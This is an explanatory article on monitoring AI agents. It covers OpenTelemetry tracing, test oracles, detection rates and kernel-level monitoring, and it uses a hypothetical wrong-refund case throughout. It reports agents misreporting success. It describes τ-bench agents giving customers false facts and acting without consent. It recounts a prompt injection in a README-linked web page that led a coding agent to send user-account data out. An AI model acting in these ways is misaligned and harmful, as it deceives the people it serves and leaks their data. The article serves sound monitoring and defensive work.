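# AI agent monitoring tools: what each kind observes and what it can tell about correctness

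## The parts of an AI agent, and what it means for one to be correct

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it look things up, call other programs and continue over several steps until a task ends. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and handle routine transactions. Agent monitoring means watching these systems to find out whether they work. Most of its methods come from monitoring ordinary web services, where a fault usually shows up as an error, a delay or a crash. Agents add a kind of fault that these methods handle badly, called a silent failure. In a silent failure, the agent gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action without producing an error, timeout or malformed output.

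Engineers call everything in an agent except the model the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools the model may call, where the agent stores its state and when it stops. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven subsystems in each, including the one with the smallest harness, about 100 lines of code. An agent harness can be confused with an evaluation harness, which wraps a finished agent and runs it against test tasks. From here on, "harness" on its own means the agent harness.

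### One refund request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund an $80 order that arrived 40 days ago. The shop's current policy allows refunds within 30 days, so the agent should refuse. But the agent's search index still contains an old policy page with a 60-day limit. The agent issues the refund, the payment tool returns a success message, and the customer receives a friendly confirmation.

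**Prompt assembly.** A model receives a block of text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It keeps nothing between calls, so for each call the harness builds a new prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message. The prompt's length is limited, and *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness that drops the oldest text to make room can lose an important early instruction.

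**Retrieval.** The harness searches the shop's documents for passages about refunds and adds the best matches to the prompt. A common method uses a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers that represent its meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. None of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined searched code this way. Matching by meaning ignores a page's age, so a superseded page about refunds can match a question about refunds as well as the current one does. Here the search returns the superseded page with the 60-day limit.

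**Model call.** The model takes the prompt and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a function. The same prompt can lead to different outputs on different runs. In this case, the first output is a request for the order's details.

**Tool call.** The harness queries the order database and adds the result to the prompt: the order was delivered 40 days ago and cost $80. On the next call, the model compares 40 with 60 and requests a refund. The harness passes the request to the payment system, which moves the money. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, which fetch information; writes, which change something; and communications to the user. The order lookup is a read and the refund is a write. Writes deserve the most care because an agent's actions on the outside world are often irreversible,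 as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) stresses. Model calls and tool calls alternate until the model produces a final reply or the harness reaches a limit, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds that will take.

**Memory.** Some harnesses save notes for later conversations. Barbaste and colleagues describe a range from a small research agent that keeps only a running list of messages to OpenAI's Codex, which maintains a memory across sessions. If the shop's harness saved a note that returns are fine up to 60 days, the mistake would persist after the conversation ended.

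**Reply.** The harness sends the customer the model's closing text: her order is within the refund window and $80 is on its way.

Wang and colleagues sort the faults of a single agent into reasoning, action, memory and security. The refund error belongs under memory, where they place unreliable retrieval, although the damage appears as an action. An engineer who saw only the refund would probably start by suspecting the model, but the model invented nothing, the arithmetic was sound, and the tools worked.

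The shop lacked a check outside the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as having a loop, tools, management of the prompt, and at least one limit, verification or fixed routine that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The shop's agent may well have a cap on the number of steps, but it has nothing that tests refund dates.

### Five levels of correctness

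Whether the refund request "worked" depends on what one asks of it. Five requirements are worth keeping apart.

| Level | What has to hold | The refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The service answered | Holds |
| Form | The output has the expected shape: readable text, valid tool calls | Holds |
| Truth | The statements in the reply are true | Fails: $80 did go out, but the order was outside the refund window |
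| Outcome | The action left the outside world in the right state | Fails: the customer has $80 that the policy did not allow |
| Procedure | The agent followed the required steps and rules | Fails: it checked the order's age, but against a superseded limit |

A web server attaches a status code to each response, and 200 means success. The code describes the exchange between two machines, and the software that sets it normally does not examine the content, so a true, false or garbled answer can each get a 200. A 200 therefore establishes correctness at the response level but not at the other four. Similarly, the payment tool's success message shows that the payment went through as instructed, but not whether the shop owed the money, because the payment system has no data on that.

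Checking only whether a program is running was acceptable for most software. According to Steinder and Franke, the standard cloud platforms check a service's health with a probe that returns only yes or no, and these platforms assume that a program gives the same output for the same input. Once engineers have tested such a program, knowing that it is running is good evidence that it works, but this is much weaker evidence for an agent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finishes building a program but leaves bugs in it, and Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and then report a success that never happened.

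An agent can succeed at one level of the table even if it fails at the level above. If the connection drops just after a legitimate refund goes through, the response fails but the outcome is right. More importantly, an agent can reach the right outcome while misinforming the customer and breaking the rules on the way. The best evidence that this is common comes from Cao and colleagues. They ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer deals with an airline's or a shop's agent, and which measures success largely by the final state of the database. They then had an LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another system's output against written criteria, check the transcripts for broken rules and false statements. The share of successes with at least one violation ranged from 27 percent for GPT-5 to 78 percent for Mistral-Large-3.

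In one of their cases, the agent got the outcome right but failed on truth and procedure. A customer wanted to move a trip to the next day, and the agent, running on Kimi-K2-Thinking, changed the booking to the exact flights the benchmark expected, which earned it full marks. But it had told the customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the airline's data said 11 p.m. When the system rejected one payment method, it also switched to another without asking the customer again, which the policy forbade. In another case, GPT-5 correctly left the database untouched but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member, although the record it had just fetched listed her as a regular one. A colleague who trusted the note could grant her compensation she was not due.

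The percentages should be read with some care because all three models belong to an earlier generation and the count does not weigh problems by harm. It treats an unanswered question the same as an unauthorised cancellation, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction between the levels does not depend on the exact rate.

Their method also exposes a trap that matters for the refund. They illustrate it with a flight change that carries a $50 fee, and list what to check in order:

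- whether the customer had logged in before the agent opened the booking;
- whether the quoted fare matches the data that the booking system returned;
- whether the quoted fee matches the policy;
- whether the customer agreed before the change;
- whether the closing message matches the final record.

Each check compares the agent's conduct with information the agent had. The refund passes every check if the retrieved page is treated as the policy. The agent looked up the order, applied the limit it had, paid what the customer asked for and described the payment accurately. Its answer is grounded, meaning that the text the agent received supports it, but that text was out of date.

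### Oracles and their errors

Someone needs to know the 30-day policy to call the refund wrong. Software testers call whatever is used to judge an output the oracle, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes as the part of a test that determines whether the result is correct. For an agent, the oracle might be a known answer, a rule, the state of a database, a person or another model.

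Good oracles are scarce. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways of automating them and observes that without automation a human has to judge the behaviour. The main difficulty is the effort this takes. For many systems, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains, nobody can check an answer without repeating the task that produced it. To check the refund, for example, a reviewer has to find the current policy, look up the delivery date and compare the two, which is all the agent had to do.

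A test of a conventional program can often compare the output with one expected value, but an agent can refuse a refund in countless acceptable wordings. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". A check has to accept the legitimate variants and still catch real failures, and adjusting it to do one better tends to make it worse at the other.

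An oracle can also share the fault it is supposed to find. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* distinguishes the source of an oracle's authority from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. If the shop replaces a crude text match with a capable LLM judge, the mechanism improves. But if the judge takes the refund limit from the same old page, the source has not changed, and the judge will approve the refund and explain its decision more clearly. The same problem occurs in ordinary software testing. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes classic test generators that record a program's present behaviour and assume it is correct, so a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code. Similarly, if the shop built its refund tests from the agent's past answers, it would write the 60-day limit into them.

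*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics because the evidence they give helps people decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. An oracle can miss a real fault or flag a sound case, so a fault detector needs two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of real faults it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound cases it flags.

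Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 20 wrong. A detector flags 16 of those 20, a true-positive rate of 80 percent, and 49 of the 980 handled correctly, a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Its net detection rate is the difference between the two, 75 percentage points. The subtraction matters because a detector can catch all 20 errors simply by flagging every request. That detector has a net rate of zero, as does one that flags requests at random, on average, because neither helps distinguish the wrong decisions from the correct ones.

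A third number, precision, is a poor substitute because it depends on how common faults are. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. In the example, the detector raises 65 alarms and 16 are real, so its precision is about 25 percent. If half of 1,000 requests were wrong, the same detector would raise 425 alarms, 400 of them real, and its precision would be 94 percent.

In the τ-bench study, Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124, about 95 percent. That is good reason to believe the flags, but it doesn't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed, because the review covered only flagged cases, which were plentiful to begin with.

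### Four places to attach a tool, six purposes for monitoring

There are four main kinds of agent monitoring tool. This division follows *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026), a report by the vendor AgentStatus. The kinds differ first in where they connect to the system.

| Kind of tool | Where it attaches | When it runs | Whose inputs | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
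| Tracing | Inside the agent, at each step | During live requests | Real users' | No, it records |
| Test suite before release | At a candidate version of the agent | Before a change goes live | Cases the team prepared | A release, but no live reply or action |
| Guardrail | In the request path, around the model and its tools | During live requests, before the input, output or tool call goes through | Real users' | Yes |
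| Synthetic probe | Outside, at the address that users reach | On a schedule, against the live agent | Scripted requests | No, it raises an alert |

A trace is the record of one request, and each timed step within it is a span. Online evaluation, which scores real conversations afterward, usually works from stored traces, so it is grouped with tracing here. In the refund case, the customer's message would reach the tracing code and any guardrail. The problem would come up in a test suite or a probe only if someone had thought to write a request like hers.

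Another way to divide the field is by what the monitoring is for. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, do this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the document in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They propose six categories, each with a guiding question:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
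- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

The team drafted the first version of the categories from 23 papers, with some help from groupings generated by three language models. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium, who devised their own categories before they saw the draft. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories as they went, while the literature review grew to 87 papers. The document puts total attendance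 at over 250, although its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The final categories organize what practitioners worried about in mid-2025, though the document says that they overlap.

The categories in the two schemes don't match one to one. A trace can serve operational monitoring when an engineer looks for slow steps, functionality monitoring when a reviewer reads the replies, and security monitoring when someone searches for signs of an attack. The $80 refund clearly falls under functionality, and arguably under compliance too, since the agent broke the shop's own rule. The NIST scheme excludes test suites run before release because it defines monitoring as measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation.

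Under functionality, Rao and colleagues list a barrier related to the oracle, which is a lack of high-quality ground truth, meaning verified right answers against which to measure a live system. Workshop participants complained of this lack, and the literature they cite also reports that such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never come.

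## Tracing: recording each step from inside the agent

Recording what an agent does is much easier than judging it, because it doesn't require verified correct answers. The code that records a trace has to run inside the agent, because someone watching the refund conversation from outside would see the customer's message and the reply, but not the search, the order lookup or the payment between them.

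Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains vendor-neutral formats and libraries for telemetry. Many tracing tools for agents build on it or can read its output.

### From function call to stored span

The recording code is known as instrumentation, and it usually comes as a library. In the shop's agent it would work like this:

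1. When the agent starts, the library replaces the functions that call the model and the tools with wrapped versions, which do the same job and also keep a record.
2. When the agent calls a wrapped function, the library opens a span. It notes the time, gives the span an identifier, and adds the identifier of the whole trace and that of the enclosing span, called the parent.
3. The library attaches attributes, which are named values such as the model's name. It can fill in some of them at once and others, such as the length of the output, only after the call returns.
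4. If the call goes to another program, the library sends the trace and span identifiers along with it. A web request carries them in a header called `traceparent`. The other program can then open its own spans under the same trace.
5. When the function finishes, the library closes the span and notes the time again.
6. The library sends finished spans in batches to a store, where a viewer uses the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree.

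A simplified wrapper for the model call looks like this:

```
def traced_model_call(prompt):
    span = open_span("chat", parent=current_span)
    try:
        reply = model_call(prompt)
        span.set("gen_ai.usage.output_tokens", reply.token_count)
        return reply
    except Exception as problem:
        span.set("error.type", name_of(problem))
        span.set_status("error")
        raise
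    finally:
        span.close()
```

The wrapper marks a span as failed only if the call itself fails, so it handles a reply containing a false statement the same way as a true one.

Some agent frameworks now emit spans themselves and need no wrapper. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists Pydantic AI, Microsoft's Agent Framework, AWS Strands and Spring AI. Adding a wrapper to one of these can produce two spans for every call.

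A trace can also lack a span for a step the agent took. Elastic, which sells a search and monitoring platform, warns that automatic instrumentation for Node.js covers web requests, database queries and calls to other supported libraries, but not tool calls, because they are the application's own logic. Developers have to add those spans by hand. Tracing also misses activity outside the instrumented process, a larger gap that the next section covers.

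Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. A tracing library may have to decide whether to keep a trace as soon as the first span opens, before the outcome of the request is known. If the shop kept a random 10 percent of traces, the trace of the wrong refund would have a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Some systems wait until the request ends and keep every trace that contains an error, but this rule would not select the refund's trace because it contains no error.

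### The names OpenTelemetry gives to spans and attributes

A store can only add up token counts from different libraries if the libraries use the same name for them. OpenTelemetry publishes shared names as semantic conventions, and most of the names for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`. Three kinds of span matter most for an agent.

An `invoke_agent` span covers a run of the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides attributes for the agent's name, its version, and an identifier that links all the requests in one conversation. A team can use the version to compare behaviour before and after a release.

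A model call gets a span named after the operation and the model, such as `chat gpt-4`, and a tool call gets one named `execute_tool` plus the tool's name. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, the top-level `invoke_agent` span has a child span for each model call and each tool call. Document searches get a `retrieval` span.

Only two attributes are mandatory on a model call under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*: the operation and the provider. Even the provider is a best guess, because several companies' models are reachable through OpenAI's interface. The recommended attributes are more useful. They include:

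- the model that answered, which can differ from the model the agent requested;
- the number of input and output tokens, which are the fragments of text that models process and providers bill for;
- the reason the model stopped, such as `stop` for a normal ending or `length` for an output that reached its limit.

OpenTelemetry requires the `error.type` attribute only if the operation ended in an error. Its examples are a timeout, an unknown host, an invalid security certificate and the server error 500, all of which are failures to complete the call. Of the five levels of correctness, these errors concern the response, not truth, outcome or procedure.

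Tools often run in a separate program, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The agent's side is the client, and the program offering the tools is the server. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* register of attributes includes the session identifier and the message type, such as `tools/list` for listing the available tools and `tools/call` for running one. A span's name combines the message type with the tool's name, as in Elastic's example `tools/call get-sum`. The tool's name also goes into `gen_ai.tool.name`, as it does for an ordinary tool call. The monitoring vendor OpenObserve cautions that `mcp.tool.name`, which a developer might expect, is not part of the convention.

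MCP also needs its own way to pass on the trace identifier, because its messages can travel over the web or directly between two programs on one computer, and the direct route has no headers. The client therefore puts `traceparent` inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. The Model Context Protocol project adopted this in a proposal that mostly documented what existing software already did. The proposal was meant to keep developers from choosing different names for the field, because mismatched names would break traces.

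Both the agent and the tool server have to support passing the identifiers. Strands Agents, the AWS framework, adds them to outgoing tool calls. To read them back in servers running in the same process, it has to patch private parts of version 1 of the MCP library, but version 2 passes them on without a patch. If the payment server doesn't use the identifiers, its spans start a separate trace, and an engineer looking at the trace of the refund conversation won't find them.

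### Prompts and replies are off by default

All of these attributes describe the calls but not their content. A library that follows the conventions does not store the standing instructions, the customer's messages, the model's replies, the arguments and results of tool calls, the search query or the list of documents found unless the team turns this on.

OpenTelemetry's reasons are that this content is sensitive and often large. Customers type names, addresses and complaints into a support chat, and privacy law may restrict where a company keeps them. Engineers who need to see response times may not be allowed to read the conversations. Long prompts also cost money to store, and some exceed the size limits that storage systems set for a single attribute.

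The conventions describe two alternatives to the default. A team can record the content on the spans, which suits a test environment or a store that complies with the privacy rules. Or it can keep the content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. In VS Code Copilot, the `captureContent` setting controls whether content is recorded. The shop would still have to decide who may read the conversations and how long to keep them.

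### The refund as a span tree

The wrong refund might look like this in a trace viewer (the names and numbers are invented). The payment tool runs on an MCP server.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent              5.0 s   no error
├─ retrieval shop-policies             0.2 s   no error
├─ chat example-model                  1.3 s   no error
├─ execute_tool get_order              0.1 s   no error
├─ chat example-model                  1.2 s   no error
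├─ execute_tool issue_refund           0.6 s   no error
│  └─ tools/call issue_refund          0.5 s   no error
└─ chat example-model                  1.5 s   no error
```

No span has an `error.type`. OpenTelemetry libraries leave a span's status unset when nothing goes wrong, so viewers show every span as successful. The spans include some attributes only if the shop has turned on content capture.

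| Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only with content capture |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent `refund-agent`, version `2.3`, conversation `c-118` | The customer's request and the closing reply |
| `retrieval` | Data source `shop-policies` | Query "refund time limit"; document `refunds-old`, score 0.91 |
| First `chat` | 1,850 input tokens, 30 output tokens, stopped for a tool call | The full prompt, including the passage with the 60-day limit |
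| `execute_tool get_order` | Tool `get_order` | Order number; result: $80, delivered 40 days ago |
| Second `chat` | 1,940 input tokens, 35 output tokens, stopped for a tool call | The model's request for a refund |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | Tool `issue_refund` | Amount: $80; result: success |
| `tools/call issue_refund` | Method `tools/call`, tool `issue_refund`, session `s-52` | The same amount and result |
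| Third `chat` | 2,000 input tokens, 60 output tokens, `stop` | The friendly confirmation |

Now suppose another customer asks for a refund on an order that arrived 20 days ago, and the shop does owe this one. The agent would run the same search, look up the order, pay the refund and confirm it. The tree would have the same shape, and the default column would differ only in its identifiers and, slightly, in time and tokens. No rule based only on the default column can distinguish the two refunds, so any such rule would have a net detection rate of about zero for this fault.

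With content capture, the trace would contain the 40 days and the 60-day limit, but not the 30-day limit, because the current policy never entered the agent. The retrieval span also gives little warning that the page is out of date. Under the conventions, it should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The score of 0.91 measures how well the page matches the query, not whether the page is still in force.

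An engineer who already knew that the refund was wrong could use the trace to find the cause. She would see that the model applied the limit in its prompt and that the limit came from `refunds-old`. She would then remove that page from the index without changing the model. This is the best argument for storing content, but it depends on someone first finding the error another way.

OpenTelemetry does have a place to write down that an answer was wrong. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* register of attributes contains four fields for evaluations:

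- `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, the quality under evaluation, such as relevance;
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, a number;
- `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, a readable verdict, with "correct", "incorrect", "pass" and "fail" among the examples;
- `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation`, the evaluator's reasons in free text.

The label exists because the number is ambiguous. A score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

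An evaluator, which can be a rule, a program or another model, produces the values in these fields. OpenTelemetry only provides a standard event to record them, as Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry. The fields can still look like a correctness check, especially on a dashboard with a column headed "correct". If the shop ran no evaluator, the fields would stay empty. If it ran an LLM judge that relied on the old page, the trace would carry the label "correct".

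### Is the standard finished?

Wang found that the conventions were still in development on August 21, with no official release. Business Tech Navigator, a technology site, describes them as a release that gives all vendors a single framework for tracing, which can suggest that the standard is finished.

OpenTelemetry's own pages support Wang. The former overview page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, had the status "Development" and said the transition plan would be updated before the conventions became stable. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now directs readers to a separate repository for the generative AI conventions, and the attribute register has the word "moved" in place of each stability label. Neither page announces a stable version.

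Wang dates the move to June 2026 and says it lets the conventions change on their own schedule. The new repository was also labeled "Development". The consultancy Rubinlake also mentions the June move in *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* and found every convention still in development after it. TrueFoundry sells a product that exports data in this format, so it has no obvious reason to understate how finished the standard is. Business Tech Navigator's account has at least one doubtful detail, an attribute called `gen_ai.tool.status`, which does not appear in OpenTelemetry's register. On the evidence up to late August 2026, the standard is usable but unfinished.

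The generative AI conventions are unfinished, which for teams that run agents mainly means that names change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 reorganised the chat history and replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.38 added the evaluation event, 1.39 the MCP conventions and 1.40 the retrieval span. Additions in version 1.41 included a count of reasoning tokens. The names `input_tokens` and `output_tokens` have replaced `prompt_tokens` and `completion_tokens`. A few attributes in the conventions are stable, including `error.type` and `server.address`.

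To keep these changes from breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry asks libraries that followed version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names by default, and to switch only when a team sets an environment variable to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. As a result, two installations of the same library can produce different names. For example, the default output of OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still derives from version 1.28, according to Groves.

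### OpenInference and the cost of rival names

Some tools use a different vocabulary. In 2023 and early 2024, when OpenTelemetry offered little for language models and there was no shared standard, several projects reasonably defined their own attributes. One was OpenInference, whose attribute names begin with `llm` where OpenTelemetry's begin with `gen_ai`. Stores that support OpenInference can read its spans.

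Problems arise when a team sends those spans somewhere else. Groves says OpenInference's adapter takes spans from frameworks that already follow version 1.37 and replaces their `gen_ai` attributes with `llm` ones. Groves puts it in the lowest tier of a personal ranking, along with the tracing platform Langfuse, which similarly converts spans to its own names. Datadog has an interest here because it builds dashboards for the OpenTelemetry names and competes with companies that don't, but anyone can check the description by looking at the spans. OpenLLMetry, another of the early projects, renamed its `llm` attributes to `gen_ai` in early 2026.

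Errors caused by mismatched attribute names are mostly invisible. If a dashboard queries `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` but the spans carry the number under another name, the chart shows zero without any error message. Suppose the shop runs two equally busy agents and moves one to a library with different names. The chart would show token use falling by half on the day of the change, which someone might mistake for real savings. An alarm for excessive spending would no longer count that agent's tokens.

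Searches can go wrong in the same way. Anhaia's blog post *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a filter on `gen_ai.request.model` that misses 40 percent of spans because one library writes `llm.model_name`. The 40 percent is a developer's illustration, not a measurement. The monitoring company Honeycomb requires `gen_ai.conversation.id` on every span to group a conversation, so a single library that omits it would leave gaps in the timeline. LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, also had an attribute mismatch in a trial described in a later section.

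Tools that use the standard names can still record data in different ways. Spring AI sends every value as text, so the store has to convert "42" to a number before adding it to anything. OpenLIT follows the standard closely in most respects, but it records tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving them their own spans, so a query that counts `execute_tool` spans would find none. *MCP Instrumentation*, from the evaluation library TruLens, uses another set of names for MCP tools, which begin with `ai.observability.mcp`.

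Teams can translate one vocabulary into another before export, and some libraries emit both old and new names during a transition. Groves advises teams to distrust claims of compatibility and inspect the raw spans, if possible with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that compares attributes with the official registry. Sending a request with a known number of tokens and checking whether that number reached the dashboard would have caught the false savings.

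### Faults that traces show well

Errors are the easiest problems to find in a trace. If the payment system times out, the `issue_refund` span fails with `timeout` as its `error.type`, and the tree shows which step failed and what the agent did next. The agent's final reply can hide such a failure, for instance by telling the customer that the money is on its way, but the failed span makes the contradiction easy to spot.

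Traces are equally good at explaining delays. OpenTelemetry's walkthrough opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The cause could be the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts, and a trace viewer shows which by displaying when each step started and ended. In the refund tree, the three model calls take 4.0 of the 5.0 seconds, so a faster order database would hardly help.

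Cost follows from the token counts. The refund used 5,790 input tokens and 125 output tokens over three model calls. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that comes to

5,790 × $3/1,000,000 + 125 × $15/1,000,000 ≈ $0.019,

or about two cents. The trace gives a good account of those two cents. It does not count the $80 as a loss, because nothing in it marks the payment as a mistake.

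Loops show up in both the shape of the tree and the bill. Imagine that the order database keeps answering "try again later" and the agent calls it 60 times. Each call succeeds as a call, so counting errors would miss the problem. But the trace has 60 `execute_tool get_order` spans where there is normally one, and the cost rises faster than the number of calls because each new prompt includes the results so far. If the first prompt has 1,850 tokens and every round adds 100, then 60 model calls consume

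60 × 1,850 + 100 × (0 + 1 + … + 59) = 111,000 + 177,000 = 288,000

input tokens, about 50 times as many as the ordinary refund. A limit on spans or tokens per request would catch this without content capture and without any knowledge of refunds.

Tracing can expose wrong tool arguments only if it captures the content of each call and a person or a rule checks that content. Suppose the agent had requested a refund of $800 on the $80 order and the payment system had accepted it. The span would be marked as successful, but its arguments would contain 800 where the result of `get_order` contains 80. A reviewer who opened the trace would notice the mismatch at once, and a programmer could write a rule to compare the two numbers.

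Reading the traces of 1,000 refund conversations at three minutes each would take a reviewer 50 hours, so it makes sense to start with complaints, errors and unusually slow or expensive requests. That selection would miss the customer who received $80, because she has no reason to complain and her request took five seconds and cost two cents.

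## What traces leave out, and how hard it is to find the faulty step

The trace of a wrong refund may be missing part of what happened. Even with a complete trace, an engineer still has to work out which step went wrong. Language models can try to find the faulty step, but on long runs they usually pick the wrong one.

### Watching the agent from the operating system

A tracing library records only the functions it wraps. If an agent has a tool for running shell commands, the library can record the command and its output. But the command may start other programs, and these can change files or open network connections without producing any spans. The shop's refund agent has a few fixed tools, so its traces miss little. Traces can miss much more of what a coding agent does, because it writes scripts and then runs them.

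Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool of that name that observes an agent from the operating system's kernel. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentSight relies on eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel, which checks beforehand that they will finish and will not corrupt memory. The agent's own code stays unchanged. The tool works in four stages:

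1. **Reading the model traffic.** The agent and the model exchange encrypted messages, so copying them from the network would be useless. AgentSight instead attaches probes to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that the agent uses to send and receive data. At that point the text is readable.
2. **Recording actions.** Other probes record when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to an address. A filter inside the kernel follows the agent's process and all its descendants and discards events from the rest of the machine.
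3. **Matching intent to action.** AgentSight links a model's reply to a later system call if the process descends from the agent, if the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a filename, web address or command from the reply reappears in the call.
4. **Interpreting the result.** A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

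Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In one, a coding agent had to build a C project whose README file led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the session a likely attack because the agent's actions did not fit the task. Another agent kept making the same web search with invalid arguments, and the second model traced the loop to the tool error. In the last case, six coding agents working as a team delayed one another by locking the same files.

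They also timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. Runs with AgentSight took 3.4 percent longer for exploring a code repository, 4.9 percent longer for writing code and 0.4 percent longer for compiling, an average of 2.9 percent. The slowdown is probably small, but the exact figures are uncertain. The 4.9 percent is a difference of 1.1 seconds, which could be ordinary variation in how fast the model answered.

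The case studies show that AgentSight can record activity that a tracing library would miss. Zheng and colleagues report no true-positive or false-positive rate, so the studies don't establish how well it detects problems.

For the refund, AgentSight would add little. It would capture the prompt with the 60-day limit, the model's request for a refund and the connection to the payment system, but it couldn't observe what happens inside the payment system if that runs on another machine. The attack on the coding agent stood out because sending a list of accounts has nothing to do with building a C project. The refund, however, matches both the customer's request and the model's stated intent. Neither the second model nor a person reading the trace could spot the error without already having the 30-day policy.

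There is also a privacy problem, because a shop that left content capture off to avoid storing its customers' conversations would now be collecting them in another way.

A system with several agents can record every step yet leave the records unconnected. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which five agents record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, each in its own log. To follow one request across agents, an engineer has to join the logs. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace identifier with the messages between agents would let the engineer follow the request directly.

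### Linking an answer to its sources

A span tree shows that a search came before a reply, but not which statements in the reply depend on which search result. Provenance tracing records which passage, tool result or saved note each claim or action depends on.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on the subject and distinguishes influence from support. A source influences a claim if it helped produce it, and supports the claim if it gives a good reason to believe it. A source can have influence without providing support, as when a false note in an agent's memory causes an action.

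Influence is much easier to record than support. The harness puts the passages into the prompt, so it can automatically log them as possible influences. But a person or another model has to read both the passage and the claim to decide whether the passage supports the claim. The survey proposes a separate label, "candidate link", for cases where text from a source could have reached a claim but nobody has established support.

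With provenance, the refund agent's record might look like this (the dates are invented):

| Claim or action | Source | Date of the source |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrived 40 days ago | Result of `get_order` | Fetched during the conversation |
| The limit is 60 days | Page `refunds-old` | Last revised March 2023 |
| The shop pays $80 | Both of the above, plus the order total | As above |
| $80 is on its way | Result of `issue_refund` | Fetched during the conversation |

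The second row shows that the agent took the delivery date from a live database. The error came from the refund limit, which it took from a page nobody had revised for years. An engineer who saw this would check whether the page was still current and find the newer one with the 30-day limit.

Steinder and Franke say that OpenTelemetry spans leave out, among other things, how fresh an agent's memory is. They want traces to link every output back through the agent's reasoning, tool calls and retrievals, and to include freshness information.

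A page's age alone is weak evidence that it is outdated, because a policy that hasn't changed since 2023 is old and still correct. A rule that flagged every page over a year old would raise many false alarms. Storing the date a page stopped applying, or a pointer to its replacement, would be better, but the shop's staff would have to fill in that field whenever they changed a policy. Staff who did that reliably might also have removed the old page from the index.

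A freshness warning also shows that a source is out of date, not that a refund was wrong. It would appear even for the customer whose order arrived 20 days ago, although the shop owed her the money. The warning is still useful because removing the outdated page prevents every later error of this kind.

Provenance tracing for agents is at an early stage. None of the benchmarks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from source to final output. They also found few systems that protect the records from later changes. That protection matters to an auditor who can't simply trust the company that keeps the records.

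### When the damage appears much later

In the refund case, the search and the payment are seconds apart. Steinder and Franke describe a harder pattern, in which an agent reads a stale record at step 3 and fails at step 18. The pattern seems plausible, but they offer it as an illustration and don't measure how often it happens.

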